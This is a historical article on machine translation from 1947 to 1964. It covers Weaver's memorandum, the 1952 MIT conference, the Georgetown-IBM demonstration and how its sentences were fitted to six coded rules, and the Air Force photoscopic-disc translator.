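# Early machine translation: its founders, the 1966 ALPAC report and what followed

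## How research on machine translation began, 1947 to 1953

Machine translation is the translation of text from one human language into another by computer. It was among the first uses proposed for computers outside arithmetic. Research began in 1947. A demonstration in New York in January 1954 made front-page news, and research then grew for a decade, largely on US government money. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), judged machine translation a practical failure. Researchers call the language of the original text the source language and the language of the translation the target language. In the early years they usually said "mechanical translation", which was accurate because the first trials used office punched-card machines or slips of paper.

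### Small memories and a pile of unread paper

Much of the early work on machine translation was about fitting a dictionary into a computer, because vocabularies were large and memories small. A computer of about 1950 could add, subtract, compare numbers and move them about in its memory, and programmers had to spell out each of these operations in binary digits, as the historian John Hutchins explains in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Two British researchers, Richens and Booth (1952), in *Some Methods of Mechanized Translation*, put the memory of the available machines at 1,000 to 4,000 "words" of 30 to 40 binary digits, or roughly 4 to 20 kilobytes. Loomis (1951), in *Mechanical Translation*, a memorandum to the Rockefeller Foundation's Warren Weaver, reported that SWAC, a Los Angeles computer whose builder wanted to try it on translation, had room for 256 memory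 words in January 1951. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, estimated that German alone has between one and two million words in actual or potential use.

The demand came from science and intelligence work. Bar-Hillel thought a shortage of expert bilinguals was holding up scientific translation, at a cost that might run into millions of dollars a year. He also saw a need to scan the newspapers and propaganda of possible enemies quickly, even if inaccurately. In a later address (*Mechanical Translation*, 1952), he said that the United Nations translated about 175,000 pages a year and that the Korean War was producing about a million words a day in Chinese, Russian and Korean. Russian mattered most to US agencies because the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the adversary, and the agencies knew too little about what went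 on there.

At first, most of the founders understood machine translation as word-for-word translation, in which the machine looks up each word in a stored dictionary and prints its equivalent in the same position. The machine's uncorrected text is called raw output, and a person's correction of it is called post-editing. One of Richens and Booth's samples begins, in Norwegian, "Avlingene av høsthvete var mere variable fra år til år". Their method gives "growth m of autumn wheat was/wary more variable m from year to year". The letter m marks a plural, and the stroke separates two possible meanings of *var*. A post-editor has to turn this into "Winter wheat crops varied more from year to year", and needs to know enough about farming to see that autumn wheat is winter wheat.

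### Weaver, Wiener and Booth

Inventors in France and Russia had patented mechanical dictionaries in 1933, but the founders of the 1940s had never heard of them. Hutchins (1997), in *First Steps in Mechanical Translation*, dates the field from 4 March 1947. On that day Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to ask whether a computer might translate, even if only scientific material and only inelegantly. Weaver had guessed a good deal about wartime code-breaking, and he told Wiener that he liked to think of a Russian article as "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols".

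Wiener replied that no mechanical scheme was very hopeful, because the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague and their connotations too wide. He thought even Basic English, a simplified English of a few hundred words, was no help, because it gives so many meanings to a word like "get". Weaver answered the point about "get" by calculating that 2,000 words, plus every two-word combination counted as a single word, would still make a vocabulary of only four million. That was at least a thousand times the number of places in the memories that Richens and Booth described five years later. In his reply, as he later reproduced it, Weaver did not address the vague boundaries.

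Two days after writing to Wiener, Weaver met Andrew Booth, a British crystallographer who wanted Rockefeller money for a computer at the University of London. According to Booth's account, given by Hutchins in *The precursors and the pioneers*, Weaver thought Americans were unlikely to pay for a British machine to do calculations, but that a use outside mathematics might interest them. He suggested treating translation as a problem in cryptography. Booth had already thought of using a computer as a dictionary. The idea of machine translation therefore took hold in Britain partly as a way to justify buying a computer. Booth once misdated the conversation to 1946, and many later writers copied the error.

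### The punched-card trials

In November 1947 Booth met Richard Richens, who worked at a plant-breeding bureau in Cambridge and edited a journal of abstracts. Richens had noticed that scientists with shaky grammar translated papers in their own field better than linguists who did not know the subject. This suggested that a crude translation might be enough for a specialist.

Richens's main contribution was a way to shrink the dictionary. A Latin verb has scores of forms, and a dictionary of complete words must list them all. Richens split each word into a stem and an ending and listed the two separately. The stem *am-* ("love") goes into one list, and the ending *-at* (third person singular) goes into another, where it serves every verb of the same pattern. For 1,000 regular verbs with 100 forms each, the complete list would need 100,000 entries and the split lists 1,100.

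The machine first looks up the whole word. If the word is not in the dictionary, the machine finds the longest opening stretch that is, then looks up the remainder in the same way. Spanish *comprarlo* is split into *compr* (buy), *ar* (infinitive) and *lo* (the/it). This rule can split a word in the wrong place. Latin has the stems *desid-* (be idle) and *desider-* (desire), so the machine always treats *desideremus* as a form of "desire", even where the writer meant idleness. Richens and Booth's remedy was to enter such words whole, which uses up a little of the space saved by splitting words.

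In the punched-card procedure, an operator punched each word of the text on a card, with a number for its position. A sorter put the cards into alphabetical order, and a collator matched them against a pack of stems, then matched whatever was left over against a pack of endings. A last sort by number restored the original order for printing. Richens and Booth estimated that a 1,000-word text would take just under two hours with 5,000 stems and 5,000 endings. They conceded that a skilled translator would do it much better in little more than half the time, but pointed out that their procedure needed no linguist and would work for any number of languages.

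Storing the dictionary was also a problem on an electronic computer. Richens and Booth proposed keeping it in alphabetical order and finding each word by repeated subtraction, which would take at most ten seconds in a dictionary of 10,000 entries. The more obvious plan was to use each word's binary code as the address of its translation. At five binary digits per letter, that plan would need 2⁵⁰ addresses, about a quadrillion, to hold 5,000 entries of up to ten letters each.

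Their evidence was one sentence in each of twenty languages, chosen at random from biological writing and printed with a proper translation. To make typesetting easier, they used only languages in Roman script, plus Arabic and Japanese in transliteration, so Russian was left out. They assumed that syntax hardly matters for understanding a scientific text. The Norwegian sentence supports this, but Norwegian word order is close to English. The French one begins "v not is not/step astonish v of establish" (v marks a word left untranslated), for "It is not surprising to learn". They also warned that the machine would not recognise names, so a Mr. Kondo would come out as "Mr. near wistaria". They report no trial in which a biologist worked from the raw output alone, although that was the use they had in mind.

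The records differ on how much of this ran on a computer. The sinologist Erwin Reifler (1952), in *The First Conference on Mechanical Translation*, wrote that Booth and Richens had programmed their experiments on a computer in London. Hutchins, in *Looking back to 1952*, says that they used only punched-card equipment. Booth and Richens's own paper favours Hutchins's account, because they state there that no existing computer had enough storage to be worthwhile as a translator.

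### The memorandum of July 1949

*Translation* (Weaver, 1949), a twelve-page memorandum, brought other people into the field. Weaver circulated it with apologies for his ignorance of languages. He accepted that word-for-word translation was useless for literature, though perhaps good enough for technical papers, and made four proposals for getting beyond it.

The first concerned context. Someone who reads a page through a hole one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means rapid or motionless. If the hole also shows N words on either side, and N is large enough, the meaning becomes clear. Weaver assumed that the deciding clue is usually nearby and that only a few nouns, verbs and adjectives are seriously ambiguous. He saw that no dictionary could list every phrase of 2N + 1 words (with a vocabulary of 2,000 and N = 1 there are already eight billion), so he called for statistical studies of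 meaning. Abraham Kaplan of the Rand Corporation, a research institute in California, made one in 1950 and concluded that the most practical context was one word on each side, or two where a neighbour was an article, preposition or conjunction. The result was encouraging, but Kaplan had used mathematical texts, for which Weaver expected N to be smallest.

Weaver next argued from logic. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that a machine with a certain kind of feedback loop can deduce any legitimate conclusion from a finite set of premises. Weaver argued that, to the extent that written language is logical, translation must be "at least formally solvable". His argument assumes that a translation follows from the text as a conclusion follows from premises, and the theorem does not establish where the premises would come from.

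The code-breaking proposal drew on Claude Shannon's new mathematical theory of communication, which also covered cryptography. Weaver supported it with a wartime story about a mathematician who deciphered a Turkish message without knowing Turkish or even what language the message was in. The proposal assumed that a Chinese text could be treated as an English text in cipher. The story does not quite support that assumption, because the mathematician recovered a Turkish text that somebody still had to translate. Weaver's view of error was the more durable part of the proposal. He thought perfect translation was almost certainly unattainable, but that a translation with a stated percentage of errors was almost certainly attainable.

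Weaver placed most hope in the universal features of language. He pictured speakers shouting to one another from separate towers that share one basement, and proposed that a translator go down from Chinese to the common base and come up in Arabic. This assumes that such a base exists and that linguists can describe it. Weaver called the base "as yet undiscovered" and expected a tremendous amount of logical work before anyone could mechanise anything. His evidence was thin, consisting of a remark by the logician Hans Reichenbach about the structure of several grammars and a note that the Chinese words for "to shoot" and "to dismiss" resemble each other, much as English uses "fire" for both.

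### The first groups and Bar-Hillel's survey

Reifler, at the University of Washington in Seattle, responded early in 1950 with a scheme in which human editors would work on the text before and after the machine translated it. In Los Angeles, the Germanist Victor Oswald and Stuart Fletcher of the National Bureau of Standards worked out how to divide a German sentence into noun blocks and verb blocks and rearrange the blocks in English order. They concluded that syntax was no barrier to mechanical translation. They had written their procedures for the SWAC computer, but nobody ran them. Money was short, and Loomis passed on a report that the Californian groups were "starving and almost limited by the supply of paper and pencil".

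In May 1951 MIT appointed Bar-Hillel to the first full-time post in the field, to study the prospects for machine translation. *Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1953) lists his backers as the Signal Corps, the Air Materiel Command, the Office of Naval Research and the Rockefeller Foundation. He visited the American groups that October and wrote the survey already quoted.

Bar-Hillel ruled out accurate translation without human help for the foreseeable future, because no method existed by which a machine could choose between the meanings of a word. A human post-editor might make the choices afterwards, working word by word. Kaplan's work suggested that a neighbouring word or two would usually settle each choice, so the post-editor would not need to compare every possible version of a sentence. A 25-word German sentence with two English equivalents for each word has 2²⁵ versions, over 33 million.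 Bar-Hillel printed a sample with the alternatives in columns and invited readers to try it. However, the sample assumed a machine that could resolve the grammar and rearrange the words, which did not yet exist.

Bar-Hillel sharply criticized the common assumption that an editor could guess the words missing from a small dictionary. Ten thousand well-chosen words would cover more than 90 per cent of an average German text, but he argued that the missing words are the rare ones, which are the hardest to predict and carry the most information.

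### The conference of June 1952

Eighteen people, most of them linguists and computer engineers, met at MIT from 17 to 20 June 1952. In his opening address, Bar-Hillel said that machine translation "means no more than mechanical aids to translation". The participants disagreed mainly about where in the translation process a person should work.

Reifler wanted a pre-editor, who reads the source language and marks up the text before it enters the machine. For the German word *Hahn*, the pre-editor would see a list in German (animal, gun, water) and tag the right sense, and the machine would then print "cock", "hammer" or "faucet". Reifler argued that a pre-editor fully understands the text, whereas a post-editor must choose among alternatives while the surrounding words are also undecided. Bar-Hillel preferred a post-editor, who needs to know the subject and the target language but not the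 source language. This was presumably the attraction for an American agency with many Russian journals to translate, since a pre-editor would have to read Russian.

Bar-Hillel himself raised the weak point of his plan, which was that an editor who knew no German could not detect some mistranslated idioms. German *es gibt* usually means "there is", but word for word it is "it gives". He warned that some literal versions of such idioms "will make sense but the wrong sense". Hutchins, looking back, thinks this danger proved smaller in practice than Bar-Hillel feared, but he calls it a mistake to believe that an editor could do good work without consulting the original. Later post-editors could usually read the original.

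Oswald doubted both kinds of editor because the job requires knowledge of the field. He proposed "micro-glossaries", small dictionaries for a single subject in which most words have one meaning. In a study of nearly a hundred German papers on brain surgery, he had found that the technical nouns from the first four covered on average 80 per cent of those in each later paper. His colleague William Bull objected that such figures measure the volume of a text, not its content, and that few subjects are as narrow as brain surgery. By the end, Reifler had reduced his pre-editor's duties to marking grammar, and the participants agreed that some post-editing would be necessary.

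Bar-Hillel also showed how a machine might analyse a sentence by something like cancelling fractions. If a noun is labelled *n* and a sentence *s*, a verb such as "sleeps", which needs a noun on its left, is *s/(n)*. When a noun comes before the verb, the two *n*'s cancel and leave *s*, which means the words form a sentence. The engineers liked this method because it was arithmetic. It needed a list of every word with all its possible categories, and Bar-Hillel estimated that the list for English would have about a million and a half entries.

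The mood was nevertheless hopeful. IBM's representative, Reynolds (1954), observed in *The Conference on Mechanical Translation* that engineers, linguists and philosophers each described the obstacles in their own discipline and agreed that adequate translations were near if the other two groups did their work. Duncan Harkin, a Defense Department official, offered money for a concrete proposal that would lead to a demonstration. Reifler argued for starting with Chinese because he thought its regular grammar would allow a simpler machine, but he acknowledged that government agencies might pay more readily for Russian. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had arrived sceptical but was persuaded by the end, called for a pilot machine as soon as possible.

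Bar-Hillel returned to Jerusalem in July 1953. His successor at MIT, Victor Yngve, simulated a word-for-word translation from German that left the articles and other small words in German, and was surprised at how much he could follow. He saw word-for-word translation as a first approximation that he could improve, chiefly by adding syntax. At the end of 1953, no computer had translated a sentence.

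## The Georgetown-IBM demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York printed English translations of Russian sentences in front of scientists, government officials and reporters. The typist who had punched the sentences on cards knew no Russian. One of the translations was "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions", which is stiff but clear.

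Léon Dostert arranged the demonstration. He had been General Eisenhower's interpreter during the war. He then set up simultaneous interpretation, which many people had thought unworkable, at the Nuremberg trials and later at the United Nations. IBM donated the equipment for both, and Dostert had been a friend of its head, Thomas J. Watson, since the 1930s. At Georgetown University in Washington he ran an institute that trained linguists for government work. According to Jacob Ornstein (1955), in *Mechanical Translation*, Dostert wrote a talk full of grave doubts for the 1952 conference at MIT and destroyed it on the way there. After the conference he took his plan for a small working trial to Watson, who agreed to a joint project. Hutchins thinks Dostert also wanted to attract research money to Georgetown, and that this was probably his more important aim.

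Cuthbert Hurd, who directed IBM's applied science division, led the project with Dostert. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist who had studied in Prague, worked out the dictionary and the rules. Peter Sheridan, an IBM mathematician, spent six months turning them into a program.

The organisers gave two reasons for choosing Russian. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), said that few Westerners could read the growing number of Soviet books and journals. Dostert and Garvin told the New York Times that Russian was difficult, so a system that could translate it could handle anything. However, Newsweek's *The Bilingual Machine* (1954) pointed out that Russian and English have much the same word order, which made most of the demonstration's sentences easier to translate.

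### The computer, the dictionary and the six rules

The computer was an IBM 701, which filled a room the size of a tennis court, cost about $500,000 and was normally used for nuclear physics, rocket trajectories and weather forecasts. Sheridan (1955), in *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701*, explains how he fitted text into it. Each 36-bit word of memory held up to five letters. The dictionary was on magnetic drums, and the program and the current sentence were in a faster store made of cathode ray tubes. To find a Russian word, the program went to the part of the drums for its first letter and compared the word with the entries there, letter by letter. If the dictionary did not have the whole word, the program split it into stem and ending, much as Richens had done with punched cards.

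Macdonald (1954), in *Language Translation by Machine*, a report for a computing magazine, reported that the program had about 2,400 instructions. The dictionary's 250 entries took up 6,000 memory words. The drums held 8,192 memory words, enough for about 340 entries at that rate.

Each entry consisted of a Russian word, stem or ending, one or two English equivalents, and up to three numerical codes. The first code selected one of six rules. The second and third codes were labels, which affected the translation only when the rule for a neighbouring word searched for them. The six rules, simplified slightly from Macdonald's wording, were these:

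| Rule | First code | What the program checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Is the third code of the preceding word 21? | If yes, reverse the two words. If no, keep the order. |
| 2 | 121 | Is the second code of the following word or ending 221 or 222? | 221: first English equivalent. 222: second. |
| 3 | 131 | Is the third code of the preceding word, stem or ending 23? | If yes, second equivalent, same order. If no, first equivalent, reversed order. |
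| 4 | 141 | Is the second code of the preceding word, stem or ending 241 or 242? | 241: first equivalent. 242: second. |
| 5 | 151 | Is the third code of the following word, stem or ending 25? | If yes, second equivalent. If no, first. |
| 6 | none | Nothing | First equivalent, same order. |

The first rule dealt with a common difference in word order between the languages. Russian can put the object before the verb, as in *tol pryigotovlyayut*, literally "TNT they-prepare". In the dictionary *tol* had 21 as its third code and *pryigotovlyayut* had 110 as its first, so the program reversed them and printed "They prepare TNT". If the verb came first, no 21 preceded it and the program kept the order, which was already right for English.

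The third rule dealt with case endings. Russian often uses an ending where English uses a preposition, so Garvin gave most endings a preposition as their first equivalent and nothing as their second. Reversing the order of noun and ending put the preposition before the noun. The program chose the second equivalent when an earlier word had already supplied a preposition.

### One sentence, step by step

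The organisers and the press both liked the geometry example "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The Russian original is *vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*, in the spelling that the Georgetown group devised for punched cards. The program split five of the eight Russian words into stem and ending, which gave thirteen entries. A dash in this table marks an empty place.

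| Russian entry | First equivalent | Second equivalent | Codes | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | – | –, –, – | 6 | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal | angle | 121, –, 25 | 2 | angle |
| -a | of | – | 131, 222, 25 | 3 | "of", before "angle" |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | – | –, –, – | 6 | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation | the relation | 151, –, – | 5 | the relation |
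| -yem | by | – | 131, –, – | 3 | "by", before "the relation" |
| dlyin- | length | – | –, –, – | 6 | length |
| -i | of | – | 131, –, 25 | 3 | "of", before "length" |
| dug- | arc | – | –, –, – | 6 | arc |
| -i | of | – | 131, –, 25 | 3 | "of", before "arc" |
| k | to | for | 121, –, 23 | 2 | to |
| radyius- | radius | – | –, 221, – | 6 | radius |
| -u | to | – | 131, –, – | 3 | nothing |

The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its first code, 121, triggered the second rule, so the program checked the second code of the next entry, the ending *-a*. That code was 222, so the program selected the second equivalent, "angle". If the text had read *uglya*, the code for the ending *-ya*, 221, would have produced "coal". The ending *-a* then triggered another rule. The program found no code 23 before it, so it selected "of" and put it in front of "angle".

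The fifth rule supplied the article in "the relation" because the ending of the next Russian word carried the code 25. The ending *-u* on the sentence's last word would normally have produced "to". But the preposition *k*, whose third code was 23, had already produced "to", so the program left the ending untranslated.

The ambiguity in "coal or angle" arose only because Garvin had reduced two Russian words to the same stem, *ugl-*. Their "of" forms are spelled differently: *ugla* is "of angle" and *uglya* is "of coal". If he had entered both forms whole, as he did with the verbs, the program would not have had to choose between two meanings. Reporters took the example as evidence that the machine could choose a meaning from context, but it is much easier than Weaver's "fast", which has the same spelling in both senses.

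Before Sheridan programmed the rules, Dostert and Garvin tried them on government officials and other people in Washington who knew no Russian. Each person received a sentence and a set of cards, looked up the words, followed the instructions and produced the correct English in about five minutes. This showed that people could apply the rules without knowing Russian, but not how well the rules would work on a text that Garvin had not prepared for.

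### Sentences to suit the rules

IBM disclosed in its press release that the fit between the sentences and the rules was deliberate. The linguists first wrote the Russian sentences, then worked out how to place codes in the dictionary so that the rules would lead to the right English.

The exact list of sentences has not survived. IBM reported "more than sixty", but newspapers and magazines printed only twelve between them, and Hutchins wonders whether the organisers cut the demonstration short. Ubell (1954) reported on the front page of the New York Herald Tribune, in *It's all done by machine*, that random errors shut the computer down twice, which might be the reason. Garvin published 49 sentences in 1967, with 137 of the dictionary entries. Hutchins added those in the press and the ALPAC report and arrived at 61 different sentences, which agrees well with IBM's figure, although some of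 the ALPAC examples may come from a later showing. Sheridan gave the number as 200, perhaps counting everything the machine translated during the project.

Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain copper out of ore" and "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". About a dozen longer ones dealt with law, military affairs and other general subjects, and reporters preferred these. Michael Zarechnak, a member of the Georgetown group, later noted that there were no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and that nearly all the verbs were in the third person.

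Garvin also avoided some difficulties within the sentences. Russian has no articles, so a translation system has to decide where English needs "a" or "the". He used few sentences that needed one and wrote some of the articles into the dictionary, where the only translation of *rink-* was "the market". Russian verbs have many forms, but he used only a few and entered each one whole in the dictionary, so the program never had to analyse a verb. He gave each case ending at most one preposition, the one that he said "impressionistically seemed the most frequent".

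Some codes served a single sentence. The dictionary gave two of the several English translations of the verb *yavlyayetsya*, "appears" and "constitutes". The fourth rule chose between them by the second code of the word just before the verb. "Vladimir" had the code 241, which gave "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". "Law" and "understanding" had 242, which gave "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation" and the sentence about international understanding. Nothing about the name Vladimir makes "appears" the right translation. The verb can also mean "is", so if the dictionary had included "director", the Russian for "Vladimir is the director" would have come out as "Vladimir appears director".

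In another sentence, "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject of the verb is "science", but the program took the code from "compounds" because it was next to the verb. The result was correct only because Garvin had given "compounds" the right code. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". Garvin did even more arranging for a gunnery phrase that literally means "angle of place of target". To get the English term "angle of site", he coded "place" to be translated as "site" and "target" to be omitted.

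Other arrangements were odd but more general. In phrases like "by optical measurement", the program translated the adjective's ending as "by" and ignored the noun's ending. A grammarian would use the noun's ending, because the adjective takes its case from the noun. But English puts the preposition before the adjective, so the shortcut would have worked for other phrases of the same form. The program needed such shortcuts because it had no information about which words were nouns, verbs or adjectives, and it could swap only neighbouring items.

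### The promises and the newspapers

According to Hutchins, the demonstration probably gave machine translation the most widespread publicity it has ever had. The story was on the front pages of the New York Times and other American papers on 8 January and soon appeared in Europe. Many reporters copied the press release, so it is possible to distinguish much of what the organisers promised from what the newspapers added.

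In the release, Dostert made his best-known prediction, that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation might well be a fact "in important functional areas of several languages". He also said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. He called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. IBM warned that even this small piece of two languages had needed two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, but few newspapers repeated the warning.

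The release also contains Dostert's estimate that scientific and technical literature might need as many as 100 rules. Ubell reported this as 100 rules for 20,000 words. In an interview a month later, carried in the Globe and Mail's *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954), Sheridan spoke of 60 to 100 rules for 60,000 entries, which tripled the vocabulary without adding any rules. The demonstration had one rule for about every 42 entries, and at that rate 20,000 words would need about 480 rules. Dostert must have assumed that rules would multiply much more slowly than words. That is reasonable up to a point, since one rule can serve many words, but a single trial with one small dictionary could not show how much more slowly.

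In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) reported Hurd's promise to the New York Times that IBM would now design a special machine for translation. The machine was expected to be ready in three to five years, when the Georgetown scholars thought they would have finished their part. By October 1955, according to Ornstein, IBM was only considering such a machine and could not build it until Georgetown supplied more instructions.

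Hurd also told Plumb that the 701 could store about a million five-letter words, and Plumb pointed out that Webster's largest dictionary had 600,000 entries. Readers could easily have concluded that the machine had room for all of English. Hurd was presumably including magnetic tape in his figure. In the February interview, Sheridan said the 701 could "learn" about 500 words and that further work on languages would need another machine.

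Another doubtful statement came from Dostert. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints the Times report, in which he says that the machine rang a bell when it was given an incoherent statement or a misprint. A misprint would be easy to detect, because the dictionary would not contain it. But none of the six rules tested whether a sentence made sense, so a jumble of known Russian words should have produced a jumble of English ones.

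Reporters made the prospects sound better still. In *Robot translates nimbly*, published in the Christian Science Monitor, Kenny (1954) wrote that the machine translated about two and a half lines a second. That was the speed of the printer, which Sheridan gives as 150 lines a minute. The computer took six or seven seconds to translate each sentence. Kenny also wrote that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating "all languages" within a few years, whereas the wording in the release was only "several". Ubell attributed a similar hope to the scientists, so someone may have expressed it at the demonstration.

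Ubell went further and predicted that the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron", choosing the right meanings of "taxied" and "apron". No other newspaper reported this, and Hutchins thinks Ubell probably made it up. Translating this sentence is much harder than translating "coal or angle", because the spelling doesn't help.

Two days after the first reports, the New York Herald Tribune's editorial *Electronic Linguistics* (1954) gave the machine an "A" in grammar and compared the prospect of mass translation with Gutenberg's invention of movable type. The linguist Mario Pei (1954) replied in a letter, *A Word on Languages*, complaining of "paeans of praise" for a gadget that translated "very, very simple sentences". He was right that the sentences were simple, though he had his own interest in the matter because he wanted schools everywhere to teach a simple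 constructed language.

Other journalists were cautious from the start. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Translating Machine* (1954), a 13 January editorial, observed that 250 words were far fewer than the several hundred thousand in a language. It suggested that the results might be as stiff as the starch in one of the sample sentences, and expected the world to still need many linguists. Newsweek noted that the machine had translated "selected sentences" and that it seemed disappointingly slow to scientists who had studied the problem. Macdonald was enthusiastic about the trial but warned that "a vast amount of work is still needed". Ornstein later wrote that the publicity had tended to give the false impression that the problems were largely solved.

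### Was the demonstration rigged?

Many other researchers first learned of the project from the newspapers. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes their reaction as disparaging or dismissive. They disliked seeing research announced through the press and an unfinished system given exaggerated publicity. They also suspected that the machine had only printed complete English sentences from its memory, without translating anything.

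The published codes and Sheridan's account of the program are strong evidence against this last suspicion. The program assembled the sentence about the angle from thirteen separate entries, and anyone with the table and the rules can repeat the procedure by hand. Christine Montgomery, a colleague of Garvin's, defended the group on these grounds in 2000, saying that "the program ran" and that it rested on linguistic principles. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences. He is harsher about the others and in one place agrees that they could only have been retrieved whole from memory. But his own tables show the program assembling these sentences from separate entries too, though Garvin had coded some of the entries for one sentence only.

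A better test is whether the program could have translated anything new. In 1967 Garvin conceded that it had only "a few severely limited rules", searched only neighbouring items, and gave each word at most two translations, which he had chosen to sound natural in the selected sentences. But he maintained that the experiment was realistic, because the program had to make the two basic decisions of translation, which words to select and how to arrange them. He also claimed that it could handle any sentence within its narrow specifications if the dictionary had the words.

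Hutchins finds that this was true only of the chemistry sentences. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated many more of them, provided that they followed the same patterns. The entries that Garvin printed support him. With them, the program would translate *spyirt virabativayut yiz pshyenyitsi*, which is not among the known examples, as "They produce alcohol out of wheat". How easily a sentence could be varied perhaps depended more on its pattern than its subject, because "The price of wheat is determined by the market" is not about chemistry and is just as easy to vary. But the patterns covered only a small part of what chemists write. For the sentences about Vladimir or the angle of site, each new context would have needed new codes, which might have conflicted with the old ones.

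The demonstration was therefore a poor basis for predictions about ordinary text, though it was not a fraud. The main fault lay in the conclusions the organisers drew from it. In 1955 Dostert wrote that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation" and had not confirmed any need for human editing before or after the machine's work. Sheridan wrote that the method could be applied "almost universally". Most participants at the 1952 conference had expected some post-editing, and the demonstration was no evidence against their view, because Garvin had fitted its sixty sentences to the rules in advance. ALPAC made a related mistake in 1966 when it compared this clean output with that of full-scale systems.

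Georgetown received its first government grant for further research in June 1956. The money came from the Central Intelligence Agency through the National Science Foundation. The new team examined the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

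## Two early systems in daily use

By the end of 1964, two machine translation systems were in regular use translating Russian scientific texts into English. The US Air Force ran one in Ohio and paid post-editors to correct its output. The other grew out of Georgetown's research, and scientists at nuclear laboratories in Tennessee and Italy usually read its output without correction.

### A dictionary on a glass disc

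The Air Force translator began with a new kind of photographic storage that a Los Angeles company was developing for the military. Gilbert King, the company's chief of engineering, realised that the storage could hold a full-sized dictionary, and in 1956 the Air Force agreed to fund a translator. King thought readers could follow a word-for-word translation because the surrounding words would show them which meaning was right. He took the project to IBM in 1958, while Reifler's group in Seattle worked on the dictionary.

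*The USAF Automatic Language Translator, Mark I* (Shiner, 1958) described the first version. A ten-inch glass disc held the dictionary in 700 circular tracks that filled a band about a third of an inch wide. Each binary digit was a pair of tiny marks, white then black for 0 and black then white for 1. As the disc turned, a beam of light shone through the marks onto a detector. The beam could reach any track within a twentieth of a second. The disc held 30 million digits, about a hundred times as many as the drums that stored the dictionary in 1954.

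With so much room, the designers could enter every form of every Russian word whole. This made the dictionary more than ten times as long, but the machine no longer had to split words, and ambiguities like "coal or angle" could not arise. The Mark I did not analyse sentences. Where a word had several meanings, it printed them all, separated by slashes. It printed unknown words in red ink, spelled out in English letters.

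Shiner, an Air Force engineer, expected a reader to skim a hundred rough translations and pick one to study. He also thought that later machines might make refined human translation unnecessary. He estimated the cost of translating a word with the disc at a twentieth of a cent. The Air Force later spent about eight times that just to enter each Russian word into the machine. Macdonald (1960) was just as hopeful, and told readers of a computing magazine that the translator could cut the government's costs to "a very small fraction".

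### Longest match at the World's Fair

IBM demonstrated the Mark I in 1959 and then built a faster Mark II. By February 1964 the Mark II was in full operation at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which studied Soviet technology from a base in Ohio. That year IBM also showed a related machine to the public at the New York World's Fair. IBM's *Language Processing Systems* (1964) lists it as a separate model from the Air Force's translator. An operator in the IBM pavilion typed Russian on a keyboard, a telephone line carried the text to a computer in Kingston, New York, and a printer in front of the visitors produced the English translation.

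Bowers and Fisk (1965), two IBM engineers, explained in *The World's Fair Machine Translator* how the program looked up words. The dictionary was in reverse alphabetical order, so a longer entry always came before a shorter one that formed its beginning. The program compared the text with one entry after another and stopped at the first complete match, which was therefore the longest. In an English dictionary of this kind, "state-of-the-art" would come before "state", so the program would find the whole phrase first. Richens had used the longest match to separate stems from endings. King's team also used it for idioms, so an idiom needed a dictionary entry but no grammar rule.

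The method could go wrong when a word was missing from the dictionary. If it had "ant" but not "antic", the program might translate "ant" and then search for "ic". The designers prevented this by marking the ends of words in the text and in the dictionary.

They added some grammar by letting one search affect the next. An entry could put a code in front of the remaining text, so that the next entry had to match both the code and the word. An entry could also send the program back to an earlier word. Bowers and Fisk's example is *s gruppami*, "with groups". Russian *s* can mean "with" or "from", depending on the case of the noun after it. The program looked up *s*, which required it to find the noun's case. It then looked up the stem *grupp-* and the ending *-ami*, which showed that the noun was in the instrumental plural. It returned to *s*, chose "with", and then translated the noun. The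 two words took eighteen searches.

The program never looked more than four words to the left or right and kept no information between sentences, so it depended on Weaver's assumption that the deciding clue is usually nearby. It also missed some nearby clues. IBM printed a sample page of the machine's translation of a Russian text about machine translation. One clause read "if necessary grammatical rules is/are lacking". The Russian word for "is lacking" is the same in the singular and the plural, and the program did not use "rules", two words earlier in its own English, to choose between them. It also left out most articles. But the page is easy to follow, and visitors could read there that the translation was imperfect because of unsolved problems of grammar.

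The Fair machine's dictionary had about 150,000 entries. Its designers kept the 3,500 most used in a faster memory, where the program found three-quarters of its matches. This raised the speed from about four and a half words a second to about twenty. The printer was slower than the translation program, and a two-sentence passage took less than two seconds to translate but fifteen to send back and print.

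### A document's 109 days

In December 1962, a committee of Air Force advisers recommended a service that could translate at least 100,000 Russian words a day. The division reached this target, averaging 103,146 words per working day in the summer of 1964. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), takes this figure from a study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little.

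A Russian article went through four stages. First, a typist copied it onto punched paper tape using a Cyrillic keyboard. The typist had to recognise the letters but did not need to understand the text. The computer then read the tape and printed a raw translation at about 7,600 words an hour. Next, a post-editor corrected the English. Finally, in a stage called recomposition, staff combined the corrected text with the figures and equations and reproduced the result for readers.

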